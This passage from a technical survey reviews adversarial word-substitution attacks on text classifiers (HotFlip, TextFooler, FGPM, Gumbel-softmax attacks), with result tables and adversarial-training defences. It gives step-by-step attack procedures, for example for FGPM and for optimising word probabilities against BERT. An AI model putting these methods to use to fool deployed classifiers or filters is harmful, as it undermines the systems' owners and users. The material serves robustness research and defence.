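HotFlip was the fastest attack, taking 0.3 seconds per short Yelp review and 0.6 per long one. TextFooler took 1.0 and 8.0 seconds, and Global Search took 1.2 and 13.8. TextFooler slows down on longer texts partly because it needs another query for every extra word. It also has to run its sentence encoder on each candidate text, which the query count doesn't include.

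Limiting both attacks to a single word gives a more direct comparison. This is the attention LSTM's accuracy in per cent:

| Dataset | Before | HotFlip, one word | TextFooler, one word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes | 78.8 | 30.1 | 49.9 |
| Yelp, up to 50 words | 96.8 | 92.5 | 86.5 |
| Yelp, up to 200 words | 97.9 | 90.8 | 93.8 |

On Rotten Tomatoes, HotFlip flipped about 62% of the correct predictions by replacing a single word. Xu and colleagues attribute the classifier's weakness to the small training set, about 8,000 sentences, and to the more descriptive language of film reviews, which makes their sentiment less obvious. HotFlip could apparently pick any word, including an antonym, so some of those flips must have been correct responses to a changed meaning. More surprisingly, HotFlip did less than half as much damage as TextFooler on short Yelp reviews, even though it could choose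 from almost the whole vocabulary and TextFooler from only a few dozen synonyms. The most likely cause is HotFlip's linear estimate, which must often have picked words that had much less effect than it predicted.

### Convolutional networks, transfer and readers

Changing one word with HotFlip lowered accuracy on the short Yelp reviews by about four points for either LSTM and about 13 points for the convolutional network. The rounding attacks also needed fewer changes against the convolutional network. Xu and colleagues conclude from these results that convolutional networks are generally more vulnerable, but TextFooler is an exception in the same table. None of their TextFooler settings lowered the convolutional network's accuracy below about 87%, whereas Jin and colleagues had brought a similar network down to 1.1% on Yelp. Xu and colleagues don't discuss this difference, but their limit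 of seven changed words may explain part of it.

Results from other experiments with synonyms are mixed. Kuleshov and colleagues found the convolutional network harder to fool than the LSTM, and Ren and colleagues found the same on IMDB, but TextFooler needed to change fewer words on IMDB to fool the convolutional network than the LSTM. Max pooling, which keeps only each filter's largest value, may explain why the kind of substitution matters. An unrelated word can produce the largest value in many filters at once, which a near-synonym will seldom do. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

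Altered texts made for one classifier may also fool another. In a 2021 paper, Xu and colleagues tested BERT on texts that Global Search, HotFlip and TextFooler had altered to lower an attention LSTM's accuracy to about 75%. BERT classified 97.0% of the original short Yelp reviews correctly, compared with 92.8% of TextFooler's texts, 91.7% of HotFlip's and 78.2% of Global Search's. Xu and colleagues noticed that TextFooler pushes a review only just across the LSTM's decision boundary, and BERT's boundary is elsewhere. Global Search's better transfer is unimpressive because its output is mostly gibberish, which leaves a second classifier little meaningful text to classify.

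Crowd workers then judged 50 altered texts for each of these three attacks at each of two strengths. They assessed whether each text was a good paraphrase of the original, how natural it read, and whether its sentiment was positive or negative. On the short Yelp reviews, only TextFooler produced acceptable paraphrases. Its texts read as naturally as the originals or slightly more so, while HotFlip's became less natural as the attack grew stronger. HotFlip and TextFooler preserved the sentiment better than Global Search did.

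Xu and colleagues say that all the methods in a way "cheat" by flipping the real sentiment of the review. They describe this as a consequence of making an attack stronger, yet they also report that agreement with the original sentiment rose when HotFlip and TextFooler became stronger. With only 50 texts in each group, that trend could be due to chance. The criticism applies most clearly to HotFlip, which had no rule against antonyms.

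### Better search or better candidates?

TextFooler chose replacement words from counter-fitted vectors, and its substitutions had to pass tests of part of speech and sentence similarity. Xu and colleagues gave the five gradient attacks plain GloVe vectors, in which antonyms can be close neighbours, so the comparison changes both the source of the words and the search method. It also favours TextFooler on semantic similarity, because the Universal Sentence Encoder both filters TextFooler's candidates and computes that score. The original version of HotFlip had conditions on similarity and part of speech, but the examples suggest that the version in this comparison did not.

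Ren and colleagues ran a fairer test, in which every method draws on the same WordNet synonyms. One method picks a synonym at random. The gradient method picks the synonym with the best linear estimate. A third runs the classifier on each synonym and goes through the text in word order, as the gradient method also seems to do in the one example they print. The figures are accuracies in per cent, after the attack except in the first column:

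| Dataset and classifier | Before | Random | Linear estimate | Exact evaluation | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 86.6 | 45.4 | 37.4 | 10.0 | 5.5 |
| IMDB, bidirectional LSTM | 84.9 | 37.8 | 14.6 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| News topics, convolutional | 90.6 | 74.1 | 73.6 | 60.7 | 56.7 |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 92.0 | 74.5 | 73.8 | 62.5 | 53.0 |
| Yahoo! Answers, convolutional | 96.0 | 82.1 | 80.1 | 69.2 | 57.7 |

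Outside IMDB, the linear estimate was hardly better than choosing a synonym at random, which is strong evidence against using it alone to pick synonyms. The likely reason is that the estimate is unreliable for distant synonyms, which is also why it made "decent" look better than "fine".

The gradient works better for ranking words. Yoo and colleagues compared attacks that differed only in their search, and they also ranked words by deletion. This table gives the attack success rate on an LSTM when words are ranked by deletion or by gradient norm, with the average number of classifier queries per successful attack in brackets. HowNet is a database that describes words by their basic units of meaning.

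| Reviews | Source of candidates | Deletion order | Gradient order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | Counter-fitted vectors | 49.1% (181) | 49.3% (56) |
| Yelp | WordNet | 75.3% (205) | 75.3% (97) |
| Yelp | HowNet | 95.2% (230) | 90.0% (215) |
| Short film reviews | Counter-fitted vectors | 36.2% (27) | 35.4% (10) |
| Short film reviews | WordNet | 72.0% (35) | 72.8% (18) |
| Short film reviews | HowNet | 80.2% (50) | 76.6% (36) |

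With the first two sources of candidates, the two orders were about equally successful, and the gradient order used between a third and a half as many queries as the other. With HowNet, the gradient order was four or five points worse. Yoo and colleagues conclude that an attacker without access to gradients can use deletion and masking as excellent substitutes. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, a 2021 paper on attacks that need less computation, found that TextFooler ran about twice as fast with the gradient ranking.

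The same experiments show how much the choice of candidate words matters. Yoo and colleagues ran ten search methods against the LSTM on Yelp, with candidates from counter-fitted vectors. The methods used between 57 queries (random order) and 17,647 (particle swarm optimisation, a population method), but their success rates all lay between 47% and 55%. A plain greedy search reached 53.0% with 682 queries, while the genetic algorithm reached 51.3% with 5,212. Taking the candidates from HowNet instead, without changing the search, raised the success rate of deletion order from 49% to 95%.

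TextFooler's near-perfect results also depend on its candidates. Its search essentially uses the deletion order in this table. Jin and colleagues accepted synonyms with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 and fooled their LSTM on about 98% of the Yelp reviews it had classified correctly. Yoo and colleagues required 0.9 and a stricter test of sentence similarity, and the same kind of search succeeded on 49%. The two LSTMs differ, but hardly by enough to explain the gap.

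### What access to gradients is worth

TextFooler, a black-box attack, reduced some classifiers' accuracy to almost zero without access to their parameters, and its text stayed readable. The gradient attacks in the same comparison produced worse text. One could read these results as proof that gradients are useless for attacking text. Alzantot and colleagues gave a reason to expect worse text from gradient attacks. They argue that it is impossible to differentiate with respect to a word, and that moving to embeddings does not help because it assumes readers won't notice when every word changes to a neighbour.

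Their objection applies to the rounding attacks but not to HotFlip, which uses only the embeddings of real words and changes one word at a time. An attacker who has the parameters can also run the classifier as often as they like, and so can use TextFooler, PWWS or any other black-box attack. The strongest white-box attack is therefore at least as strong as the strongest black-box one. When HotFlip loses to TextFooler, the cause is how HotFlip uses the gradient and which candidates it was given, so the comparisons don't show that an attacker gains nothing from the parameters.

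This reply shows only that access to the parameters can't hurt. An attacker who uses the parameters just to run TextFooler offline gains unlimited queries but doesn't use the gradient. Whether the gradient itself helps depends on how much computation it saves, and that saving depends on how many texts the attacker has to consider.

For a single synonym swap, the search is small. A 200-word review with 50 candidates per word has 10,000 altered versions, and a graphics processor can classify them all quickly, so an attacker can test every swap directly and the gradient only saves queries. This matters most when queries are limited. Yoo and colleagues found that at the smallest query budgets, ordering words by gradient or at random succeeded more often than ordering them by deletion or masking, which use one query per word before the first swap.

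The search is much larger when the attacker may use any word in the vocabulary or must change several words together. Wallace and colleagues faced such a search for their trigger phrases. They used the linear estimate to pick a short list of candidates and ran the classifier only on those. None of the gradient methods that Xu and colleagues or Ren and colleagues tested runs the classifier on a short list before choosing a word.

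An owner testing a classifier has its parameters and needs to know how it fares against the best available attack. Weak results from a gradient attack don't show that the classifier is robust, because a query attack may succeed on the same texts. An outsider without the parameters can't run a gradient attack directly. Even TextFooler may not work for them, because it needs the class probabilities and, as Xu and colleagues point out, a real service may return only the label.

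## 2020 to 2021: Gradient steps towards listed synonyms, and their use in training

Using the gradient saves little computation when attacking a single review, but much more when training a classifier on altered texts, because training goes through tens of thousands of texts several times. Adversarial training therefore brought gradient attacks back into use after query attacks had overtaken them.

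### Why training needs a fast attack

Altered texts are most useful for training if they fool the classifier in its current state, which changes with every update. The retraining experiments with TextBugger and with the attack of Lei and colleagues used texts altered beforehand. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that altering texts beforehand was slower and less accurate than sampling substitutions at random, while running the attack during training brought large gains.

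Query attacks are too slow to use in training. In their 2020 paper, Wang and colleagues timed several attacks on an LSTM that sorts news articles. PWWS took 141 seconds per article and a genetic search took 236. Running PWWS once on all 120,000 training articles would take more than six months. Their own attack, the Fast Gradient Projection Method (FGPM), took 0.15 seconds per article, or about five hours for the whole set.

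### The Fast Gradient Projection Method

FGPM works as follows:

1. For each word of the original text, list as synonyms all words within a Euclidean distance of 0.5 in counter-fitted GloVe vectors.
2. Run the classifier forwards and backwards to get the input gradient gᵢ of the loss at every position i.
3. At each position, find the synonym whose embedding e′ gives the largest value of gᵢ · (e′ − eᵢ), where eᵢ is the embedding of the current word.
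4. Compare these values across positions and make the single swap with the largest one.
5. Stop if the label has changed and fewer than 25% of the words differ from the original. Otherwise go back to step 2, up to a fixed number of rounds.

The "projection" in FGPM's name refers to projecting the difference between the two embeddings onto the direction of the gradient, not to rounding to the nearest word. Wang and colleagues multiply the length of that projection by the length of the gradient. This gives the ordinary dot product, so FGPM uses the same linear estimate as HotFlip, restricted to a list of synonyms.

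In the invented example, FGPM therefore makes the linear estimate's mistake and replaces "good" with "decent", which raises the score by 0.12.

FGPM can repair this mistake in the next round, because it may change the same position again as long as the new word is on the original word's list. At "decent" the gradient is (−0.1, 2.0), and the linear estimate is that switching to "fine" will lower the score by 0.84. The actual drop is 0.36, which leaves the score 0.24 below where it started. The attack succeeds if that flips the label. Otherwise, the linear estimate at "fine" again ranks "decent" as the best swap for this position, and the attack will alternate between the two words until it runs out of rounds, unless another position offers a better swap.

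The distance limit in step 1 doesn't prevent such errors, because it applies to the counter-fitted vectors, while the size of the error depends on distances between the classifier's own embeddings. Two words can be close in one set of vectors and far apart in the other.

### Strength, speed and transfer

Wang and colleagues attacked 200 texts from each of three datasets: news articles on four topics, DBpedia descriptions in 14 categories, and Yahoo! Answers questions in ten categories. They compared FGPM with the 2016 sign rule (restricted to synonyms), the greedy search of Kuleshov and colleagues, PWWS, and a later version of the genetic attack. The table shows accuracy after each attack, in per cent.

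| Dataset and classifier | No attack | Sign rule | Greedy | PWWS | Genetic | FGPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, convolutional | 87.5 | 72.0 | 45.5 | 37.5 | 30.0 | 37.5 |
| News, LSTM | 90.5 | 61.5 | 35.0 | 30.0 | 26.5 | 31.0 |
| News, bidirectional LSTM | 88.5 | 65.0 | 40.0 | 29.0 | 25.5 | 32.0 |
| DBpedia, convolutional | 99.5 | 80.5 | 52.0 | 55.5 | 36.5 | 40.0 |
| DBpedia, LSTM | 99.0 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 52.5 | 38.5 | 45.5 |
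| DBpedia, bidirectional LSTM | 99.0 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 50.0 | 37.0 | 47.5 |
| Yahoo!, convolutional | 71.5 | 38.0 | 21.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| Yahoo!, LSTM | 72.5 | 43.0 | 19.5 | 12.5 | 5.5 | 17.0 |
| Yahoo!, bidirectional LSTM | 73.5 | 36.5 | 19.0 | 11.0 | 7.0 | 10.5 |

FGPM's attack success rate ranged from 52% to 92%. In all nine rows it was higher than the greedy search's and lower than the genetic search's, and it was roughly equal to PWWS's. Each cell covers only 200 texts, so differences of a few points mean little.

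The linear estimate does much better here than in the test by Ren and colleagues, where it was hardly better than a random synonym outside IMDB. The gradient method in that test seems to have gone through the text in word order. FGPM also uses the estimate to choose the position, recomputes the gradient after every swap, and can replace the same word more than once. It also takes its synonyms from a different source. Any of these could explain the difference, and no experiment separates them.

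These are the times in seconds per news article:

| Attack | Convolutional | LSTM | Bidirectional LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign rule | 0.37 | 8.4 | 22 |
| Greedy | 1.4 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| PWWS | 0.61 | 141 | 141 |
| Genetic | 4.8 | 236 | 457 |
| FGPM | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

FGPM is clearly the fastest, but the size of its lead depends partly on how well the other programs were written. PWWS needs far fewer classifier runs than a greedy search over every swap, yet it took 44 times as long as that search on the LSTM, probably because its program ran the classifier on one text at a time while the greedy search used batches. On the convolutional network, PWWS would take about 20 hours to process the 120,000 articles, which is slow but feasible.

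Texts that FGPM altered to fool one news classifier lowered the accuracy of the other two by 6.5 to 23 points. Texts altered by PWWS lowered it by 4.5 to 23 points, so using the gradient does not seem to make the altered texts more specific to the classifier under attack. Transfer was strongest between the two LSTMs and weakest from either LSTM to the convolutional network.

Wang and colleagues describe the altered texts as basically consistent with the originals in grammar and meaning, but they did not test this with human readers, and FGPM checks neither part of speech nor context. Their examples include "the clothe industry" for "the apparel industry", "my universities age daughter" for "my college age daughter", and "also fact another course" for "also doing another course". A reader would still understand these questions and probably assign them the same topic, so they are adversarial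 examples, though few people would take them for normal English.

### Training against FGPM

The training method attacks every text with FGPM as training proceeds, using the current parameters, and minimises

α J(x, y) + (1 − α) J(x_adv, y) + λ ‖F(x) − F(x_adv)‖

Here x is the original text, x_adv the altered one, y the correct label, J the loss and F the vector of logits. The first two terms ask for the right label on both texts. The third term, logit pairing, penalises any difference between their logits. Wang and colleagues set both α and λ to 0.5. On the same 200 news articles, accuracy in per cent was:

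| Classifier | Training | No attack | PWWS | Genetic | FGPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | normal | 87.5 | 37.5 | 30.0 | 37.5 |
| | adversarial, no pairing | 89.5 | 77.0 | 75.0 | 78.0 |
| | adversarial, with pairing | 89.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| LSTM | normal | 90.5 | 30.0 | 26.5 | 31.0 |
| | adversarial, no pairing | 92.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| | adversarial, with pairing | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
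| Bidirectional LSTM | normal | 88.5 | 29.0 | 25.5 | 32.0 |
| | adversarial, no pairing | 89.5 | 86.5 | 86.0 | 86.5 |
| | adversarial, with pairing | 89.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |

The gain also holds against attacks not used in training. PWWS and the genetic search use no gradients, so the training can't have worked only by making the gradients useless to an attacker. Pairing helps only when combined with the loss on the altered texts. When Wang and colleagues kept the pairing term but dropped that loss, the convolutional network's accuracy under the genetic search was 29%, no better than with normal training.

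A long review gives an attacker many more words to change than a short news article does. Yang, Wang and He (2022), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*, ran PWWS on 1,000 IMDB reviews against classifiers trained this way. The convolutional network's accuracy was 85.0% on the unaltered test set and 63.6% under attack, and the bidirectional LSTM's was 85.1% and 72.2%. With normal training, both scored below 1% under attack. Even with this training, PWWS still fooled the convolutional network on roughly a quarter of the reviews it otherwise classified correctly.

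The defence and the attacks in this result used the same definition of a synonym, which favours the defence. Yang and colleagues also note that this kind of training takes dozens of times as long as normal training, even with fast attacks. Their alternative adds a term to the normal loss that pulls each word's embedding towards those of its listed synonyms and away from those of random other words, without running any attacks. Under PWWS it reached 81.1% for the convolutional network and 79.0% for the LSTM.

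### Moving the text vector to the decision boundary

Meng and Wattenhofer's attack, also from 2020, moves towards listed synonyms by a different route. It keeps the synonym that moves the text vector furthest towards the decision boundary, and measures that movement as

(v′ − v) · u

where v and v′ are the text vectors before and after the swap, and u is the unit vector from v to the nearest boundary point, which DeepFool finds. The attack leaves the word alone if every value is negative, and then ranks the remaining words afresh.

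With two classes, if a single linear layer turns the text vector into logits, the boundary is a flat plane, and the distance to it is the gap between the two logits divided by a constant. The synonym that moves the text furthest towards the boundary is then the one that shrinks the gap most, and computing the class probabilities exactly for each synonym would pick the same word. The film reviews that Meng and Wattenhofer print fit this account. Converting the printed probabilities back into logits gives a gap of about 2.1 times the printed distance at almost every step. DeepFool adds a decision only with three or more classes, where it selects which rival class to move the text towards.

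In their comparison with PWWS, both attacks used WordNet synonyms. Each cell gives the attack success rate, then the share of words changed:

| Dataset and classifier | PWWS | Meng and Wattenhofer |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 89.0%, 3.6% | 96.1%, 3.2% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 84.1%, 3.8% | 99.1%, 3.0% |
| News, convolutional | 86.0%, 10.0% | 86.5%, 16.3% |
| News, LSTM | 79.9%, 15.3% | 87.1%, 14.9% |

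Meng and Wattenhofer's attack probably leads PWWS on IMDB because it re-ranks the words after every swap, while PWWS ranks them only once. The lead may also be smaller than it looks, because Ren and colleagues' published figures for PWWS on their own IMDB classifiers work out to 94% and 98%. Meng and Wattenhofer ran their own attack on the whole test set but PWWS on only 1,000 texts, because the PWWS program was too slow to run on more.

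Crowd workers labelled 90% of the altered film reviews correctly, against 92% of the originals. For news the figures were 81% and 90%, which suggests that some of the successful attacks had changed the topic or made it unclear. The workers also rated how similar the altered texts were to the originals, from 1 to 5. Altered reviews scored 3.40, but even identical pairs of reviews scored only 4.13.

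Each attack needs one run of the network per remaining word in every round, plus one per synonym, so it lacks FGPM's speed. Meng and Wattenhofer still used it for adversarial training. They fine-tuned classifiers they had already trained, attacking them again in each epoch (one pass through the data). The attack's success rate fell gradually, and the share of words it had to change rose at first. Accuracy on unaltered texts declined on IMDB but not on news. They tested the retrained classifiers only against their own attack.

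### Real words or embedding noise

Miyato and colleagues had trained classifiers on perturbed embeddings that do not correspond to any word. This method takes one extra gradient per text and no list of synonyms. If it also protected against word substitution, training would not need an attack that produces real text.

Ebrahimi and colleagues made the first direct comparison, on their character-level news classifier. They trained one copy with noise on the character embeddings, one on random character changes, and one on HotFlip's changes. Then they attacked each with HotFlip's beam search.

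| Training | Error on unaltered texts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Embedding noise | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Random character changes | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| HotFlip changes | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Real changes chosen by gradient helped most on both measures. But character changes are a special case, because changing a single letter can move a word's vector a long way.

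Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, ran the test at word level, on a bidirectional LSTM and a convolutional network for IMDB reviews. One kind of training used noise within a fixed distance of each word, at the best of several distances. Another used real substitutes chosen by HotFlip's linear estimate. Their own method used mixtures of synonyms. The figures are accuracies in per cent:

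| Training | LSTM, no attack | Genetic | PWWS | Convolutional, no attack | Genetic | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 88.5 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 87.2 | 7.0 | 11.3 |
| Embedding noise | 84.6 | 20.1 | 11.7 | 84.5 | 36.7 | 46.2 |
| Real words, linear estimate | 83.2 | 72.5 | 66.7 | 80.3 | 51.2 | 74.1 |
| Mixtures of synonyms | 82.5 | 79.0 | 77.1 | 81.7 | 78.2 | 76.2 |

Training with noise helped a little, while training with real words helped far more but lowered ordinary accuracy slightly more. The invented example shows one reason real words worked better. A circle of radius 0.1 around "good" contains neither "fine", 0.22 away, nor "decent", 0.67 away. A circle wide enough to reach both consists almost entirely of points that match no word, and a classifier that must label all of them correctly has less freedom to learn the task.

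The other reason is that when a review contains "good", training with added noise updates the embedding of "good" but not that of "decent", whereas swapping in "decent" updates the embedding of "decent". Dong and colleagues tested how much of the protection comes from the embeddings by freezing them and training a new LSTM on top in the normal way. Under the genetic attack, the new network's accuracy was 7.9% with ordinary GloVe vectors, 65.6% with vectors from training on real words, and 73.4% with vectors from training on mixtures.

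A mixture is a weighted average of the embeddings of a word and its synonyms, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The training uses gradients to search for the weights that most harm the classifier's predictions, with a penalty for spreading the weight over many words, which keeps the mixture close to a real word's embedding. Without the penalty, the convolutional network's accuracy under PWWS was 61.6% instead of 75.7%, which is further evidence for staying close to real words. However, training on mixtures or real words had an advantage over training on noise, because the attacks used the same synonym lists.

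Yang, Liu and He (2024) point out in *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* that attackers can get substitutes from word vectors, a thesaurus or a language model, and that training on one list protects much less against another. They returned to training with noise, which needs no list, and tested it on BERT. Their version takes one gradient step per text instead of the usual five, and starts each step in the direction of the previous epoch's noise. They used the computation saved to train for 30 epochs instead of ten. On IMDB, accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 24.5% with ordinary fine-tuning to 70.8%, with no loss on unaltered reviews. Five-step noise had reached only 26.3%, a figure they took from an earlier paper.

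So noise can protect a classifier considerably, and some of its earlier failures may come from too little training. But Yang and colleagues did not test recurrent or convolutional networks, and BERT starts with embeddings and layers already trained on a vast body of text. For the classifiers in this report, the evidence still favours training on real words over noise when the defender can guess the attacker's list well.

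### Cheap attacks in training, stronger ones afterwards

*Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, by Yoo and Qi (2021), uses the gradient only to rank the words. A word's importance is the sum of the absolute values of the derivatives with respect to its embedding. The attack then goes through the words in that order and tries synonyms found with counter-fitted word vectors. A small network checks that the sentence keeps its meaning, replacing the much larger encoder in TextFooler. Attacking 1,000 IMDB reviews took 5,988 seconds, compared with 17,268 for TextFooler.

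Yoo and Qi reduce computation further by attacking only a fifth of the training texts, once before each epoch. Attacking more of them did not make the classifier more robust. They trained only BERT and the closely related RoBERTa. On IMDB, the attack used in training succeeded on 42.9% of texts before the training and 12.7% after it. TextFooler's success rate fell much less, from 85.0% to 66.0%, and PWWS's from 87.5% to 70.9%. On brief film reviews, TextFooler's success rate against BERT fell by only one point, to 90.6%.

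That gap between the training attack and a stronger one appears throughout this work, because training has to use a fast attack, while an attacker with one text has time for a slow search. In the HotFlip experiment, the training attack computed the gradient once and made all its changes together, while the test used a beam search that recomputed the gradient at each stage. The search still succeeded on 69% of texts, which Ebrahimi and colleagues attribute mainly to this mismatch. Dong and colleagues' convolutional network, trained on words chosen by the linear estimate, kept 74.1% accuracy under PWWS but only 51.2% under the genetic search, even though a language model restricted the genetic search and not PWWS. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks in NLP via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, suggest that the gap arises because training on one substitute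 at a time moves only that synonym's embedding, so a correct prediction with one synonym is little evidence of a correct prediction with its neighbours.

Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026), in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, ran Yoo and Qi's attack on a convolutional network and an LSTM that classify short film reviews. It cut the convolutional network's accuracy from 76.8% to 44.3% with about 16 queries per review. A genetic search cut it to 5.8% with about 92 queries, but it changed 21% of the words instead of 14% and did not check part of speech or sentence meaning. Despite using more queries, the genetic search took 66 seconds compared with 117 for Yoo and Qi's attack, probably because the checks in their attack took longer than running such a small classifier.

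## 2021 to 2026: Optimising probabilities over words, and how these classifiers are tested now

FGPM jumps from one real word to another, and its linear estimate is least reliable for long jumps. Rounding attacks take small steps but end at vectors that match no word. From 2021, several attacks instead gave every candidate word at a position a probability, adjusted the probabilities in small steps, and only then chose real words. The synonym mixtures that Dong and colleagues used for training are also weighted averages, but the training never turns them back into text.

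### A probability for every word

Let πₖ be the probability of word k at one position. A classifier can't read a probability, but an attacker who has its parameters can feed it the average embedding

e(π) = Σₖ πₖ eₖ

If one word has probability 1, the average is that word's embedding. The derivative of a class score with respect to πₖ is g · eₖ, where g is the input gradient at the average. Shifting a little probability from one word to another therefore changes the score at the rate given by the linear estimate. Unlike in FGPM, the attacker recomputes g after every small shift.

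In the invented example, all the weight starts on "good". The score's initial rates of change are −0.42 towards "decent" and −0.18 towards "fine", so the first steps favour "decent". Once "decent" has about a fifth of the weight, however, the gradient has changed enough that moving weight to "fine" lowers the score faster. The lowest score any mixture of the three words can reach is −0.2475, with 7/8 of the weight on "fine" and 1/8 on "decent". Taking the most probable word then gives "fine", the better substitute.

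### The Gumbel-softmax step

The best mixture lies at (0.75, 0.95), which is not the embedding of any word. The Gumbel-softmax method reduces this problem by optimising over random mixtures that lie close to single words. Each word has an adjustable number θₖ, and its probability is the softmax of these numbers. The method draws a random number uₖ between 0 and 1 for each word and computes the weights

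wₖ = exp((θₖ + nₖ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((θⱼ + nⱼ)/T), with nₖ = −log(−log uₖ)

The noise nₖ follows a Gumbel distribution because this makes the word with the largest θₖ + nₖ a random draw with exactly the probabilities πₖ. The noise doesn't depend on θ, so backpropagation can pass gradients through the formula to θ.

The temperature T controls how close the mixture comes to a single word. Suppose there are two candidate words and θₖ + nₖ is 1 higher for the first. The first word's weight is 0.73 at T = 1, 0.88 at T = 0.5 and 0.99995 at T = 0.1. A low temperature therefore gives the classifier an input close to real text. But the derivative of the weight shrinks by a factor of about 400 between T = 1 and T = 0.1, which leaves the attacker little gradient to follow.

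The noise should be particularly useful against max pooling. In the earlier review "clever plot and solid acting", replacing "solid" with "competent" creates a new winning window, but the gradient at "solid" is zero. With a weighted average of the two embeddings, the window "competent acting" wins only when "competent" has more than 54% of the weight. Without noise, an attacker who starts "competent" at 10% gets a zero gradient, so the weights never change. With Gumbel noise at T = 0.5, "competent" exceeds 54% in about one draw in eleven, and those draws produce a useful gradient.

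### The Gumbel Attack of 2018

Yang and colleagues were the first to use the method against word-level classifiers, in the 2018 paper that also retested the sign rule. They trained two networks. The first scores the positions in a text, and the second gives probabilities over the 500 most frequent words for each chosen position. Training adjusts both networks to make the classifier change its label, and the classifier receives an average of the word embeddings with Gumbel-softmax weights. To attack a new text, the program inserts the most probable word at each of the highest-scoring positions, without running the classifier.

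On IMDB, the Gumbel Attack lowered a convolutional network's accuracy by 25% when it changed two words. The Greedy Attack, which chooses from the same 500 words by running the network on each one, lowered it by 75%. For reviews padded or cut to 400 words, the Greedy Attack needs 400 runs to rank the positions and 1,000 to choose two words. On the LSTM, the Gumbel Attack, but not the Greedy Attack, did worse than the sign rule with gradient-ranked positions.

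Random noise also made training on IMDB erratic, so Yang and colleagues first trained the second network on exact evaluations of 1,000 reviews. The attack's advantages were speed and transfer. Texts made for one network fooled networks of other designs about as often.

The attack does nothing to preserve meaning, because the 500 words are chosen only for being common. Crowd workers still labelled 75.8% of 200 successfully altered IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 83.3% of the originals. In the 2020 journal version, Yang and colleagues note another limitation, which is that the attacker must fix the number of changed words before training.

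### Fitting the probabilities to one text

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, drop the two networks and optimise a separate table of numbers for each text, with one row per position and one column per vocabulary word. The attack has these steps:

1. Draw a batch of Gumbel-softmax mixtures from the table and feed the average embeddings to the classifier.
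2. Compute the margin loss max(z_y − z_r + κ, 0), where z_y is the logit of the correct class, z_r the highest of the other logits and κ the lead that the attacker wants.
3. Add a penalty for text that a language model finds improbable and another for drifting from the original meaning, and adjust the table by gradient descent.
4. After the last adjustment, draw real words from the table's probabilities and run the classifier on the result. Draw again until the label changes or the limit on draws runs out.

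The attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.5% on news topics and from 93.0% to 1.8% on IMDB. Guo and colleagues also drew texts from a table fitted to another network, GPT-2, and submitted them to BERT. This needed only BERT's predicted label and cut its accuracy on IMDB to 8.5% with 116 queries per review, while TextFooler cut it to 13.6% with 1,134. Guo and colleagues attacked only transformers, the type of network that includes BERT and GPT-2. The first steps would also work on an LSTM or a convolutional network, since both read their words from an embedding matrix, but most of the evidence for such an attack still dates from 2018.

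### Between the average and the sampled text

Step 4 needs repeated draws because the attack optimises its loss on mixtures of words, but the final text must fool the classifier with actual words. In the invented example, suppose that the label flips when the score falls by at least 0.15. An equal mixture of "fine" and "decent" lowers the score by 0.18, which flips the label. Drawing one of the two words lowers the score by 0.24 half the time and raises it by 0.12 the other half, so half of the draws fail.

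A second source of error appears when several words change, because Guo and colleagues draw the word at each position independently. If two swaps work only together and each has probability 1/2, one draw in four contains both. The gap is still narrower than in rounding, because when the table puts nearly all its probability on one word per position, the classifier receives almost exactly the text that is drawn later.

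*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) computes the loss on real text. It uses one set of weights for which positions to change and another for which word to use from a short list that a language model supplies. Before each evaluation, it samples definite choices from these weights to produce a text for the classifier. The gradient from that text then adjusts the weights, and the remaining approximation is in this update. Against BERT on short film reviews, the attack success rate was 93.5% in 3.65 seconds per text, compared with 85.7% in 11.44 seconds for the method of Guo and colleagues.

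*Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; first posted in 2021) presents T-PGD, an attack that is closer to rounding. It perturbs the embeddings by gradient steps, then uses a language model trained to fill in missing words to decode the network's perturbed internal vectors into text. These three later attacks were built mainly for transformers. Researchers later applied the other combination to the prompts of large language models, using the gradient to find candidate swaps and exact evaluation to choose among them.

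### Recent tests on recurrent and convolutional classifiers

LSTMs and Kim's convolutional network remain standard test targets, but researchers now mostly attack them with queries. The 2026 experiments of Singh and colleagues are a partial exception, since they include Yoo and Qi's attack, which ranks words by gradient. The other two attacks are BAE, which takes its replacements from BERT, and their own genetic search. Besides the convolutional network's results on film reviews, they report these accuracies in per cent, with queries per text in brackets:

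| Texts and classifier | No attack | Gradient ranking | BAE | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LSTM | 77.9 | 38.6 (14) | 25.0 (57) | 7.0 (89) |
| News, convolutional | 91.6 | 82.2 (27) | 73.9 (114) | 56.9 (204) |
| News, LSTM | 91.6 | 77.5 (25) | 73.5 (116) | 62.1 (205) |

The gradient-ranked attack used about a quarter of BAE's queries and was the least effective in every row. But the attacks follow different rules about which words they may use, and the genetic search again changed more words than the others, so the table does not isolate the effect of using the gradient.

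### Defences that limit the derivatives

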